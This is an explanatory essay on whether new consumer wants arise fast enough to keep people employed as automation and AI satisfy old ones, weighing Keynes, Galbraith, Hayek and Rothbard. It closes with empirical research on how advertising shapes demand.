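# Do markets create new wants faster than automation satisfies old ones?

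## What the question asks: wants, production and work

Economists have disagreed for about two hundred years over what happens to work when machines make the things people need. Some expect people to run short of wants, or at least of wants that take human labour to satisfy. Others expect new wants to keep appearing, and new jobs along with them. The best-known forecast comes from the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) tried to picture the economy a hundred years later.

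Keynes wrote during a slump, which he regarded as a distraction from the longer trend. He estimated that the standard of living in Europe and the United States had risen about fourfold in the modern age, and he predicted that the richer countries would be four to eight times better off again by 2030. An eightfold rise in a century requires growth of only 2.1 per cent a year. He also thought that, within his own lifetime, farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter as much human effort.

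Keynes thought that what people would do with the gain depended on what sort of needs they had. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. Relative needs might never be satisfied, since the standard rises as their neighbours get richer. Absolute needs could be, and he counted them as satisfied once we "prefer to devote our further energies to non-economic purposes". By this definition, a person's absolute needs are satisfied when they value an afternoon off more than what the afternoon's wages would buy, even if they would still enjoy a better dinner.

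In his essay, Keynes's fifteen-hour week is closer to a proposal for rationing work than an estimate of how much people would have to do, though later writers often treat it as an estimate, as in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*. Keynes thought habit so strong that everybody would want some work in order to be content, so he suggested three-hour shifts to spread what remained as widely as possible. In fact, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s.

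New products can add to absolute needs as well as relative ones, and Keynes did not say how fast that might happen. Nobody could buy a course of penicillin in 1930, for example, and a patient who wants one today is not trying to outdo the neighbours.

### Where a want comes from

A want is demand-driven if a person would have it whether or not any producer tried to satisfy it, as with hunger. A want is supply-driven if it exists because someone produced or promoted the thing desired. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the term "dependence effect" for wants that depend on the process that satisfies them. Friedrich Hayek replied that a want can be learned from others and still be important.

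Most purchases serve some wants that existed before the product and some that its production or marketing created. People wanted to talk to absent relatives and find their way home long before smartphones existed, and the phone does both more cheaply than letters and paper maps did. But nobody in 1985 missed having a feed of strangers' holiday videos, and the preference for this year's camera over last year's owes a good deal to advertising. Some buyers also want the newest handset because their colleagues have it, which is a relative need in Keynes's sense. Buyers pay one price for all of this, so sales figures don't show how much each want contributed.

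Keynes's distinction also divides wants differently from this one. For example, a man may want a bigger house than his brother's without having seen an advertisement for houses.

The origin of a want matters little for employment, because spending on a want created by advertising pays wages as reliably as spending on food does. Origin matters more for whether satisfying the want leaves people better off, and for whether firms can keep creating new wants as old ones fade.

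### How a want fills up

Marginal utility is the extra satisfaction a person gets from one more unit of a good, or from one more dollar of spending. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell sets the satisfaction from machine-made goods at 10(1 − e^−K), where K is the quantity consumed and e is about 2.718. The first unit adds 6.3 points of satisfaction, the second 2.3, the third 0.9 and the fifth about 0.1. The total never reaches 10, however large K grows. Satiation is the point at which more of a good adds little or nothing, and on this curve a person is more or less satiated after five units.

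Spending starts to fall well before that. If shoppers balance their purchases sensibly, prices stay in proportion to marginal utilities, so spending on a good rises and falls with its quantity multiplied by its marginal utility, as long as nothing changes for the other goods. On Trammell's curve, that product is 3.0 at half a unit, 3.7 at one unit, 2.7 at two and 0.7 at four. Someone with two units would still want a third, but the good already takes a shrinking share of their budget because each doubling of the quantity now cuts its marginal utility by more than half. Trammell chose the formula for illustration, and evidence is needed to show how closely any real good follows such a curve.

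Income elasticity is the percentage rise in spending on a good when income rises by one per cent. Suppose a family's income goes up by 10 per cent, from £30,000 to £33,000. Its spending on food rises by 5 per cent, from £4,000 to £4,200, so the income elasticity of food is 0.5. Its spending on holidays rises by 20 per cent, from £2,000 to £2,400, which gives an elasticity of 2. Economists call anything with an elasticity above one a luxury, meaning only that its share of the budget grows as the budget does. Food is not a filled want here, since the family still buys more of it, but its share of the budget falls.

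### Two meanings of "unmet demand for work"

The phrase can mean that customers still want things only people can provide. That concerns labour demand, the amount of human work employers and customers will pay for at a given wage. It can also mean that people still want paid jobs, whether or not they can find them. That concerns labour supply, the amount of paid work people offer at a given wage.

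Unmet wants and unemployment can easily occur without each other. Suppose that at £15 an hour the care homes in a town would pay for 10,000 hours of work a week, and the town's workers offer 8,000. Old people go short of care, but everyone who wants a job has one. If the homes then buy lifting machines and will pay for only 5,000 hours, the old people may be perfectly well looked after, but workers can't sell 3,000 of the hours they offer.

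Wanting something is not enough to create labour demand either, because people also need money to buy it. Keynes described the slump of his time as "unemployment in a world full of wants".

Labour demand and labour supply can also shrink together, and then the loss of work need not be a misfortune. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, reported the economist Alex Tabarrok's argument that 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. Cutting two days out of five removes as many hours of work as laying off two workers in five, but only the layoffs leave those workers without a wage. Daniel Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, a lecture at Gresham College, said that people might still want jobs even if the money came from somewhere else, because many feel that they contribute to society through their jobs and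 some find direction in them.

These arguments also often refer to the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to people as pay for work. The rest goes to the owners of machines, land and companies. The labour share is roughly 60 per cent, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Trammell and the economist Alex Imas in 2026. It can fall while wages rise. If an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 and total pay rises from 60 to 120, workers earn twice as much, but the labour share falls from 60 to 12 per cent.

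### The lump of labour

According to Angry Bear's *As Common as Ditchwater*, David Schloss made up a mock "theory of the Lump of Labour" in 1891, when writing about why working men disliked piece work. The theory holds that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work one worker or machine does is lost to the others. Economists call this a fallacy, and Tom Walker, in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, describes how often they make this charge against plans to share out working hours.

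A small example shows what is wrong with the lump-of-labour theory. A hundred bakers earn £20 a day each and together sell 1,000 loaves a day at £2. A new oven, which costs almost nothing, doubles the number of loaves each baker can make. The customers want no more bread, so fifty bakers lose their jobs and the price falls to £1. The theory leaves out the £1,000 a day that customers no longer spend on bread. If they spend it on haircuts, it pays fifty barbers £20 each.

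Keynes defined technological unemployment as the discovery of ways to save labour "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". This definition compares two rates and doesn't assume a fixed amount of work, although his prediction of a fifteen-hour week may sound as if it does.

David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, has argued confidently that the new uses will win. "Human wants and needs are anything but fixed," he wrote in a16z's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* (May 2026). When an important input gets cheap, he argued, firms can sell products that were not worth making before, and people whose food costs less spend more on housing, health, travel and their pets. A good deal of history supports him. Farming employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2 per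 cent in 2017, while farm output almost tripled and the workers moved to other jobs. After spreadsheets arrived, the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about a million and a half financial analysts. Imas, talking to Patel, made a similar point with an older example. Around 1820, the economist David Ricardo came to fear that machines would take the jobs of his day. They did, but the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is now higher than at any time except 2000.

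This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks demand is about to run out. George concedes in a note that one person can use only so many smartphones and that a third car is probably too many for a household, but he denies that demand for thinking is anywhere near such a limit. His examples, which include robotics and biotechnology, are reasonable.

But new wants alone don't support his conclusion that people will have the work. Suppose customers spend the £1,000 they saved on bread on haircuts, but a machine cuts the hair, and the company that owns it pays five people £20 a day each and keeps the other £900. The customers' new want is just as real as before, but fifty-five people have work where a hundred did. Whether the other forty-five find work depends on what the owners do with the £900, and if they buy things that machines make, the same problem recurs.

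Susskind calls the step that George skips the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". HRM Online quotes him on the point that technology does increase the amount of work to be done, but people may not be the best placed to do the added work. In his lecture he pointed to British farming, which produces about five times what it did in 1860 with a tenth of the workers, and to British manufacturing, which produces about 150 per cent more than in 1948 with 40 per cent of the workers. These figures show that output and employment in an industry can move in opposite directions for a very long time. They don't prove that work is becoming scarce overall, because the workers who left found jobs in other industries. Susskind thinks a general shortage of work is possible later in the century, but that for now the jobs will exist and people may struggle to move into them.

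An obvious objection is that wages adjust. In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, Josh Hendrickson (2026) argues that an employer picks a person over an AI system when w/L < c/A, where w is the hourly wage, L is what the worker produces in an hour, c is the hourly cost of computing and A is what the AI system produces in an hour. Say a clerk writes four letters an hour, and the AI system writes five using £10 of computing. The clerk gets the job at any wage below £8. If the AI system improves to fifty letters and nothing else changes, the clerk still gets the job at any wage below 80p. But Hendrickson expects demand for computing to push up its price, and cheap labour to encourage firms to invent new tasks for people. He accepts that the argument guarantees some work but does not by itself rule out subsistence pay.

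Matthew Barnett made this point more strongly in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He argued that someone willing to work for almost nothing can always find a job, so the number of jobs is the wrong thing to ask about. He was writing about AI that can replace people at every task, and even then he thought faster innovation could keep wages up for many years. Trammell expects the labour share to fall towards zero in the long run but takes no position on absolute wages. He notes that they rise in the simplest models, but thinks they could also fall to zero. So rejecting the lump of labour fallacy does not settle what will happen to pay, and people who reject it still disagree widely.

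### Five steps from new wants to paid work

The argument that new wants will keep people employed has to get through five steps.

1. Old wants fill up as goods get cheaper, which releases money and workers. Lighting is a good example. Diane Coyle, in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), cites William Nordhaus's estimate that an hour of good reading light cost three hours of labour in the mid-nineteenth century and under half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now about 2 per cent of British GDP.
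2. New wants appear, through invention, advertising, imitation or plain curiosity, and they appear quickly enough to absorb what the old ones released.
3. Someone who has the new want can pay to satisfy it.
4. The goods that satisfy it need human labour, at a wage worth having.
5. People choose to do the work instead of taking the gain as free time.

Whether new wants appear faster than automation satisfies old ones is only the first part of the question. Even if they always did, workers could be left idle, because machines might satisfy the new wants too, or the people with those wants might have lost their wages and be unable to pay. Employment also depends on people choosing to work, but a decline in that can be good news. If people would rather have more free time, fewer jobs are needed, and Keynes expected people to make that choice.

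## Galbraith's claim that production creates the wants it satisfies, and Hayek's reply

If people's jobs depend on new wants appearing, it matters where those wants come from. Galbraith (1958), in *The Affluent Society*, argued that in a rich country producers increasingly create them. He wanted to know why the United States, already so well supplied, still treated higher output as its main goal, and he thought economists had protected that goal from the implications of one of their own ideas.

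If marginal utility falls as people get more, a country should care less about extra output as it gets richer. Galbraith thought economists had dodged this conclusion. They pointed out that people with enough bread buy something else, and that the first television need not please them less than the first loaf did. They also refused to compare one person's satisfactions at different times. A man who once wanted a roof that didn't leak and now wants cable television and "eccentric loafers" has changed in the meantime, so nobody can prove that the loafers matter less to him than the roof did. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1958) objected that economists had never meant this theory to show that output was as urgent as it had been a century earlier. Galbraith thought the theory offended common sense but admitted he couldn't disprove it, so he asked where the later wants had come from.

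### The dependence effect

From his answer he built an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Making more goods is important for the sake of the goods only if they satisfy urgent wants.
2. In a rich society, production creates many of the wants that the extra goods satisfy.
3. A want is not urgent if the process that satisfies it also created it.
4. Therefore such wants cannot justify producing the goods that satisfy them.

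Galbraith thought production created wants in two ways. One is emulation, which needs no effort from the seller. "One man's consumption becomes his neighbor's wish," he wrote, so each sale makes others more likely. He drew on the economist James Duesenberry, who thought that in a society devoted to raising its standard of living, the desire for better goods could drive spending more strongly than the needs those goods were meant to satisfy.

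The other route is advertising and salesmanship, which producers pay for. In an early edition of his chapter *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith put American spending on advertising at about $10 billion in 1956. In the last edition he put it at about $110 billion in 1987, though prices had roughly quadrupled in between. He conceded that not all of this went into creating wants, but he thought a firm launching a product now had to manufacture the demand as well as the product.

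Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, making him crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots or orange squash another. If the man did nothing to bring on the demons, other people should help him find the shirts. But if he bred the demons himself, and each shirt stirs them up further, Galbraith suggested that he might ask whether he needs more goods or fewer demons.

Two more of his comparisons give different reasons for thinking that created wants can't justify production. Galbraith argued that a want an advertising agency has to arouse can't be very pressing, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. He also described a town doctor who knocks people down with his car to keep the hospital full, while a kindly citizen goes on collecting money for more beds. The injured pedestrians want hospital beds very badly, but the beds only make good a harm the doctor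 did. The second, more interesting reason is that satisfying created wants, however strong they are, may leave people no better off than if everyone had left them alone.

### Why a rich country keeps producing

Galbraith thought that extra goods mattered little and that governments worried about falling output because people lost their jobs. In the mild American recession of 1954, output slipped from $364.5 billion to $360.5 billion, and unemployment doubled from 1.6 million to 3.2 million. He estimated that ordinary growth would have added about $20 billion of goods, nearly a third of federal spending at the time. He thought the lost wages hurt the people out of work, while hardly anyone noticed the missing goods.

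Galbraith asked his readers to imagine a president running for re-election on one of two records. In the first, productivity has risen sharply, with half the gain going into extra output and half into extra unemployment. In the second, productivity has not risen at all, but everyone has work. Galbraith thought any politician would prefer the second. The first, with more output and more unemployment, is roughly what people now fear from automation.

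In Galbraith's view, contrived wants do employ people, and a potter urgently needs to pay rent even if the want for chamber pots is not urgent. He began his chapter on consumer demand with the economist Wilfred Beckerman's warning that creating enough wants to absorb productive capacity might become a chronic problem in a country like the United States.

Galbraith wasn't confident that sellers could keep creating new wants, because persuasion has to grow along with output. He half-jokingly pictured a day when there is so much advertising that "since all speak, none can hear". People would then save their money and pay off their debts, and unless somebody else spent more, output would fall and unemployment would rise.

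Galbraith took debt more seriously, because sellers were persuading people to want things they could not yet afford and then lending them the money. Between 1956 and 1967, American consumer debt rose by 133 per cent, while disposable income rose by 86 per cent. He warned that if frightened families stopped borrowing, sales would drop, more people would lose their jobs, and the remaining borrowers would become frightened too. He noted in the 1998 edition that the country had so far survived.

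Galbraith wanted to spend more on public services such as schools, which he thought would give steadier employment than wants that sellers had to keep stirring up. He also wanted people's incomes to depend less on production. Murray Rothbard, a free-market economist who disliked the whole scheme, explains in the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* that unemployment pay would rise in a depression until it almost matched the going wage. A country could then produce less without ruining the people who lost their jobs.

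### Hayek on learned wants

Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist and defender of free markets, accepted the first part of this argument. In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Hayek (1961) called it perfectly true that people would want none of the amenities of civilisation if they didn't live among others who provided them. He thought innate wants were probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy.

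Hayek denied that a want is unimportant just because people are not born with it. Nobody longed for novels before somebody wrote them, and his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not arise spontaneously. Schools set out to give children a taste for literature, and sometimes employ writers to help. By Galbraith's reasoning, satisfying this want also created it, so the want should count for nothing. Hayek thought that anyone who accepted this reasoning would have to dismiss music and painting as well.

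Literature is a strong counterexample, so the premise that a want is not urgent if production created it fails as a general rule. It also answers the point of the doctor story, because creating a want and then satisfying it can leave someone better off, as when a person learns to love novels and has novels to read.

Few readers would pay to lose their taste for Austen, but many smokers have paid to lose their taste for cigarettes, and both tastes came from contact with the product. Since production created both wants, Galbraith needs some other way to tell wants like the reader's from wants like the smoker's. But Hayek did not show that the wants Galbraith disliked, for tailfins and detergents, are more like the reader's than the smoker's.

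Hayek's other objection concerns deliberate selling. Galbraith wrote that wants "depend on" production or are its "fruits", and Hayek suspected him of using vague words to suggest that producers determine what people want. Hayek argued that no producer can do this, because each competes with the others for customers' attention, and habits and neighbours also influence what customers want. Even someone who heard from only one seller would soon learn more from the example of other buyers. Hayek conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine wants, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity.

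But Galbraith's argument doesn't need any one producer to control what people want. If ten car makers advertise, none of them can decide which car a family buys, but together they may well persuade it to buy a car instead of taking the bus, or to replace its car every three years instead of every eight. Hayek accepted that producers' joint efforts are one element of the environment that shapes people's wants. Only measurement can show how large that element is, and neither man measured it.

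The usual evidence against Galbraith has the same gap. His critics often cited the Edsel, a car that Ford promoted heavily but few people bought. In a biography of Galbraith on Econlib, the economist David Henderson adds the case of General Motors. Galbraith wrote in 1967 that the company's designs set the fashion in cars rather than followed it. General Motors had about half the American market then, but less than half that share by 2005. This counts against Galbraith's claim about General Motors. But drivers who stopped buying its cars mostly bought another company's, so its decline does not show whether the car makers together had created a want for cars.

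Hayek was also unpersuaded by the argument from emulation. He recalled people in Europe who went without enough food to keep up a respectable appearance. They spent money on display while they still had urgent wants they couldn't afford to meet. So even a society in which people spend to impress each other could have good uses for more output.

### Rothbard and Reisman on contrived and genuine wants

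Rothbard went further than Hayek and denied that advertising creates wants at all. An advertiser can try to persuade, he argued, but each person has to adopt for himself the values he acts on. If advertising determined what people do, he added, Galbraith could not have resisted it long enough to write a book against it. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks advertising is irresistible, but Galbraith's claim does not depend on that, because advertising can create wants in some people even if others resist it.

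Rothbard's complaint that Galbraith gives no standard for telling created wants from legitimate ones is more damaging. Galbraith comes closest to a standard with the hungry man, who doesn't need to be told about food. The economist Reisman (1961), in *Galbraith's Modern Brand of Feudalism*, asked whether a man with pneumonia needs to be told about penicillin. He does, and his want is as urgent as any. So having to inform or persuade a buyer doesn't show that the want is trivial.

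Reisman concluded that needs always start with buyers, and that advertising only tells them which goods will meet those needs. This explains penicillin well. For a luxury watch, he would have to say that the buyer already needed to be admired and the advertisement told him how. If a need can be as broad as comfort or esteem, almost any purchase fits the claim, which then survives only because no evidence could count against it. This report's distinction between supply-driven and demand-driven wants has the same weakness, because how much of the want for a phone is new depends on how broadly one describes the old want.

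Rothbard also asked why a business would create a want when it could serve one that already exists. If shoppers want a cleanser that saves them rubbing, selling them one is far easier than convincing them that cleansers ought to be blue. He added that if firms could create wants at will, they would not spend so much on finding out what customers like. This is a good argument against the idea that firms fully control wants, though firms also study customers to learn what will persuade them. The argument about cost holds only while plenty of unserved wants are within reach. If automation satisfies the easy ones, persuading people that cleansers ought to be blue may become cheaper than serving the wants that remain.

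Rothbard's argument about satiation was stronger. He predicted that few people would refuse an extra few thousand dollars a year or struggle to spend it, and people who keep working for their last thousand must value it more than the free time they give up. Galbraith could reply that sellers had contrived the wants people spend that last thousand on.

### A case for redistribution

The philosopher Alexander Douglas uses the dependence effect in a way that doesn't require Galbraith to be right about every advertised good. *Contrived desires, affluence, and welfare* (Douglas 2016, European Journal of the History of Economic Thought) starts from an argument by the Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou. Pigou argued that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Critics answered that nobody can prove this, because there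 is no common scale for comparing people's satisfaction.

Suppose a government takes £1,000 from a rich woman and gives it to a poor man, who spends it on heating. Pigou's argument requires showing that he gains more than she loses. But if she would have spent the money on a contrived want, and satisfying that want would have done her no good, she loses nothing. It is then enough to show that he gains something, without comparing the two of them. Douglas interprets a contrived want as a kind of misinformation about one's own preferences, so satisfying it can be worth nothing to her. He also thinks Galbraith was chiefly arguing for redistribution, although Galbraith himself said that the balance between public and private spending was by far the more important question.

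This is ingenious, and it gets round the objection about comparing people. But the woman avoids a loss only if the want was a mistake or would disappear with the money. If she still sees the advertisements and longs for the handbag, she will feel the loss. The government would also have to know which part of her spending sellers had contrived, and Rothbard said nobody could identify that.

### Judging welfare when tastes change

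Economists usually judge how well off people are by those people's own preferences. This works badly when the event they are judging has changed those preferences.

Suppose Anna has Fridays off. She could work them for an extra £90 a week, which would exactly cover the instalments on a new phone and watch. A free Friday is worth £120 to her and the gadgets are worth £50 a week, so she stays at home. Then an advertising campaign raises the gadgets' value to her to £150 a week, and she takes the Friday shift and buys them. Judged by her tastes before the campaign, she has given up a £120 day off for £50 worth of gadgets and is £70 a week worse off, but judged by her tastes now, she is £30 a week better off.

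Both sums are correct. Settling the matter by asking whether Anna is more satisfied now than before would mean comparing her states of mind at different times, which the economists in Galbraith's account refused to do. Without that comparison, Galbraith cannot prove that loafers matter less than a dry roof, and the economists cannot prove that the campaign and the extra shift have made Anna better off. When he is careful, Galbraith claims only that nobody can assume any longer that welfare is greater at a higher level of output, and that "It may be the same." Hayek's point about literature does not refute that claim, but it does refute the bolder version, in which the last part of output has no utility at all once one sets aside the advertising.

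The two sums agree when an advertisement only tells people about a better way to get what they already wanted, as with Reisman's penicillin. If the advertisement changes what people care about, the sums differ, and somebody has to decide which tastes count.

Philosophers have asked when a desire is really a person's own. Robert Arrington, in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), argued that a desire is autonomous if the person accepts it as hers on reflection. Since few people disown the desires that advertising gives them, he thought advertising seldom violates anyone's autonomy. Roger Crisp replied in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (1987) that people often don't know how they came by such a desire. An advertisement may sell a watch by playing on a hidden wish for power or sex, and a buyer who understood this might reject the desire.

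So Crisp would want to know how Anna feels about the watch once she has learned how the campaign worked on her. If she laughs and keeps it, her new tastes seem the right ones to judge by. If she feels cheated, her old ones seem better. This test seems sensible, but it has to be applied to each buyer separately, and it can give different results for two people with the same watch.

### Three claims to keep apart

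Galbraith's view of wants contains three claims that can be true or false separately, though his readers often accept or reject them together. He claimed that producers cause many of the wants they satisfy, that such wants are less urgent than others, and, with some misgivings, that these wants keep people in work.

Most of the argument has concerned the claim about urgency, which bears on whether people are better off and how much a government should tax them. It makes little difference to employment, because people also earn wages by meeting contrived wants. If people give up their less urgent wants first in a slump, some potters will lose their jobs. This is a reason to doubt that these wants keep people in work, but one can study that question directly.

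Galbraith's causal claim matters for automation because, if firms can create wants, they need not run out of things to sell when people have everything they would have thought of for themselves. Hayek accepted that people learn most of their wants from what is produced. It remains disputed how much deliberate selling adds to those wants, and whether it raises total spending or only shifts it between products.

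Galbraith wrote that "assured production means assured income for those who produce" the goods. This was roughly true in 1958, because making more of almost anything took more workers. He knew that output and jobs did not always rise and fall together, as in his story about the president, but he expected politicians to respond by raising output until everyone had a job again. That works only if the extra output requires extra workers, and it may not when machines do the work. Hayek was defending the worth of learned wants and had no reason to discuss this. Rothbard's prediction that people would always find a use for another thousand dollars means that they would spend it, but not that any of it would be paid to someone as wages.

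## How advertising changes what people want and buy

Galbraith thought that sellers create many of the wants they satisfy, while Hayek thought that sellers are only one influence among many. Judging between them depends on knowing how advertisements affect the people who see them. Bagwell (2003) explains in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* that nineteenth-century economists hardly discussed advertising. They mostly studied markets in which buyers have fixed tastes and already know every product and its price, so they have no reason to respond to advertisements.

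Economists have since offered three explanations for why real buyers respond to advertising. An advertisement may give people information they lacked, or it may change their tastes. It may also be something they consume along with the product, like the music in a restaurant, in which case their tastes need not have changed.

### Informing, persuading and adding to the product

Suppose 1,000 people live in a town and 400 of them have heard of a new hand cream. The most each person would pay for a jar varies evenly from nothing to £10, so at a price of £5 half the people who know about the cream buy one. If K is the number of people who know about it and p is the price in pounds, the shop sells K × (1 − p/10) jars, which is 200 here. An advertising campaign then tells another 200 people about the cream, and sales rise to 300. On this informative account of advertising, the new buyers were already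 willing to pay £5 for softer hands and only needed to hear about the cream.

Many advertisements contain almost no facts. The economist Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that even these inform people indirectly. A firm gains more from a first purchase if the buyer is likely to come back, so firms with good products have the most reason to advertise, and shoppers who try heavily advertised products will tend to do well. Richard Schmalensee objected that a bad product may be cheaper to make, in which case its maker could gain even more from each new customer.

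On the persuasive account, the advertisement changes how much people want the cream. If the campaign reaches only the 400 people who already knew about it but doubles what each would pay, the shop sells 400 × (1 − p/20) jars, which at £5 is again 300. Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman formalised this idea in 1978, and Molinari and Turino use a version of it in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*. In their model, a household's satisfaction depends on c − B, where c is the amount of a good it consumes and B rises when firms advertise that good. If a campaign raises B from zero to two, a woman who uses ten jars a year gets only the satisfaction that eight used to give her. She has to buy twelve to feel as she did before, which puts her in much the same position as Galbraith's man with the demons.

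In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists should explain behaviour by assuming that tastes don't change. On this view, people buy trainers to produce something else they want, such as prestige, and a pair produces more prestige when everyone has seen a champion wearing them. In symbols, Z = g(A) × X, where X is the number of pairs, A is the advertising, g(A) is the prestige each pair yields and Z is the buyer's total prestige. If a campaign doubles g, each pair gives its buyer twice as much prestige, and she will pay up to twice as much for the pair.

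Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, treated advertising as something people consume. Satisfaction is U(A, X, Y), where A is advertising, X is the advertised product and Y is everything else people buy. More advertising makes an extra unit of X more satisfying, as mustard does for a sausage. People may enjoy an advertisement or dislike it, and if they dislike it they have to be compensated for watching, which television companies do with free programmes. The economist John Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, points out that in this model an advertisement can raise the value of a new product by making people discontented with what they already own, just as well as by flattering them. The theory can therefore describe what Galbraith complained about, even though it assumes that tastes never change.

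The table shows how many jars the shop would sell at three prices.

| Price | Before the campaign | If it informs | If it persuades or adds to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 320 | 480 | 360 |
| £5 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| £8 | 80 | 120 | 240 |

If the shop keeps its price at £5, it sells another 100 jars whether the campaign informed people or persuaded them. It could find out which by trying other prices, because persuaded buyers will accept a higher one. Real firms often change their prices, products and advertising together, which spoils the test. Even a full set of prices couldn't show whether the campaign changed buyers' tastes or whether buyers have stable tastes for the cream and the advertisement together, since both would produce the last column. These two explanations differ mainly over which of the buyer's tastes to use in judging whether she is better off.

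Economists also compared whole industries. If advertising mostly persuades, it should protect established brands, and industries that advertise heavily should have a few large, profitable firms. In 1964 Lester Telser compared 42 consumer industries and found only a very weak link between advertising and domination by a few firms. William Comanor and Thomas Wilson then found, in 41 industries, that profits were higher where firms advertised more. But profitable firms may have more to spend on advertising, and a firm with a high margin on each sale has more reason to advertise. Bagwell concluded from decades of such work that no one account is right for every market.

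### Business stealing and market expansion

An advertisement's effect on the number of wants in an economy depends less on why it works than on where the extra sales come from. Suppose 100 people in a town buy brand A of a product, 100 buy brand B, and everyone else buys neither. Brand A then runs a campaign and gains 30 customers.

| | Brand A | Brand B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 100 | 100 | 200 |
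| All 30 come from brand B | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| All 30 are new to the product | 130 | 100 | 230 |
| The campaign also helps brand B | 130 | 115 | 245 |

Three advertising campaigns in a town might each bring brand A 30 extra customers. If all 30 switch from brand B, the campaign is pure business stealing, and people in the town want no more of the product than before. The other two campaigns expand the market. Brand A's manager, who sees only A's own sales, can't tell the three campaigns apart.

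Molinari and Turino use a number between zero and one, γ, to measure how much one firm's advertising cancels another's. In simplified form, brand A's sales are its sales without advertising, plus the effect of its own campaign, minus γ times the effect of brand B's. Suppose each brand would have 100 customers without advertising, and each runs a campaign that would add 30 on its own. If γ is one, each brand sells to 100 + 30 − 30 = 100 customers, so both have paid for advertising without gaining sales. If γ is a half, each sells to 115, and if γ is zero, each sells to 130.

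When γ is one, neither firm can safely stop advertising, because it would lose 30 customers to the other. Business stealing can therefore sustain a large advertising industry without adding to anyone's wants. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, estimated that American firms spent about $173 billion a year on advertising, or $500 a person, and needed extra sales of roughly $3,500 to $5,500 per household to recoup it. These estimates don't show that advertising increases total spending, because each firm could be right to expect to lose sales on that scale if it stopped alone, even if households would spend the same in total with no advertising.

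Even the 45 new customers in the last row of the table may have given up something else to buy the product. They have a new want, but they spend more overall only if they save less or work more.

### Why the effect is so hard to measure

Randall Lewis and Justin Rao studied 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms randomly chose who saw their online advertisements. In a typical retail campaign, the firm spent 14 cents on each person, and people spent an average of $7 with the firm over the period. About half of any extra sales would be gross profit, so the firm needed each person to spend an extra 35 cents on average to earn a 25 per cent return on its advertising.

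That is an increase of 5 per cent, but it is hard to detect because spending varied so much. Most people bought nothing during the campaign and a few spent hundreds of dollars, so the standard deviation of spending, a measure of how far people differ from the average, was $75. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao calculated that an experiment with 100,000 people in each group would fail about three times in four to distinguish this successful campaign from one that had no effect. Detecting the difference reliably takes about a million people in each group. They also reported that the typical range of uncertainty around a campaign's return was more than 100 percentage points wide. A firm might learn only that its return was somewhere between a 50 per cent loss and a 50 per cent profit.

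Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't is a less reliable way to measure its effect than a randomised experiment, because firms choose whom to show it to. Suppose an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each sale brings $30 of profit. It pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. Now suppose the firm aims it at people whose chance of buying was already 10 percentage points higher than other people's. Lewis and Rao estimate that this existing difference can be 600 times as large as the effect of the advertisement.

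These experiments were designed to measure only the advertiser's gains. To tell whether ads expanded the market or took sales from rivals, researchers would also have to measure the rivals' sales, which vary just as much.

### Television advertising for established brands

Shop scanners record what every brand sells, and television advertising varies from town to town, so researchers can combine the two to get round some of these difficulties. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) matched television advertisements for 288 well-known brands of packaged goods, such as Diet Coke, to weekly sales in 12,671 American shops between 2010 and 2014. Firms buy most of their television slots months ahead, often in bulk, so the number of advertisements shown in a town in a given week is partly luck. Shapiro and colleagues compared each shop's sales across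 weeks with more and less advertising, allowing for prices, the season and national trends. As a check, they compared shops in neighbouring counties that belong to different television markets, where shoppers are much alike but see different amounts of advertising. The results were nearly the same.

Shapiro and colleagues found that 10 per cent more advertising raised the median brand's sales by 0.14 per cent, counting both immediate and later purchases. For two thirds of the brands, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Earlier reviews of published research had put the average effect more than six times as high as the average they found. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that journals favoured large results, and that many researchers credited advertising with sales that would have happened anyway, because firms advertise more in the places and seasons where people already plan to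 buy. Before they adjusted for this in their own data, their estimate for the median brand was twice as large.

These effects are usually too small to pay for the advertising. A brand with median sales of $341 million a year and a median television budget of $10.5 million could buy 10 per cent more advertising for about $1 million. At the median effect, it would sell about $480,000 more. If it keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar, it makes about $140,000 and so loses about $860,000. Shapiro and colleagues did this calculation for each brand and found that more than 80 per cent lost money on the advertising they ran in an average week. Only about a third did better with their whole advertising schedule than they would have with no advertising, though many of the estimates were too uncertain to be sure. After talking to managers, the researchers think some wrongly believe that advertising works,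 and others would risk their careers by proving that it doesn't.

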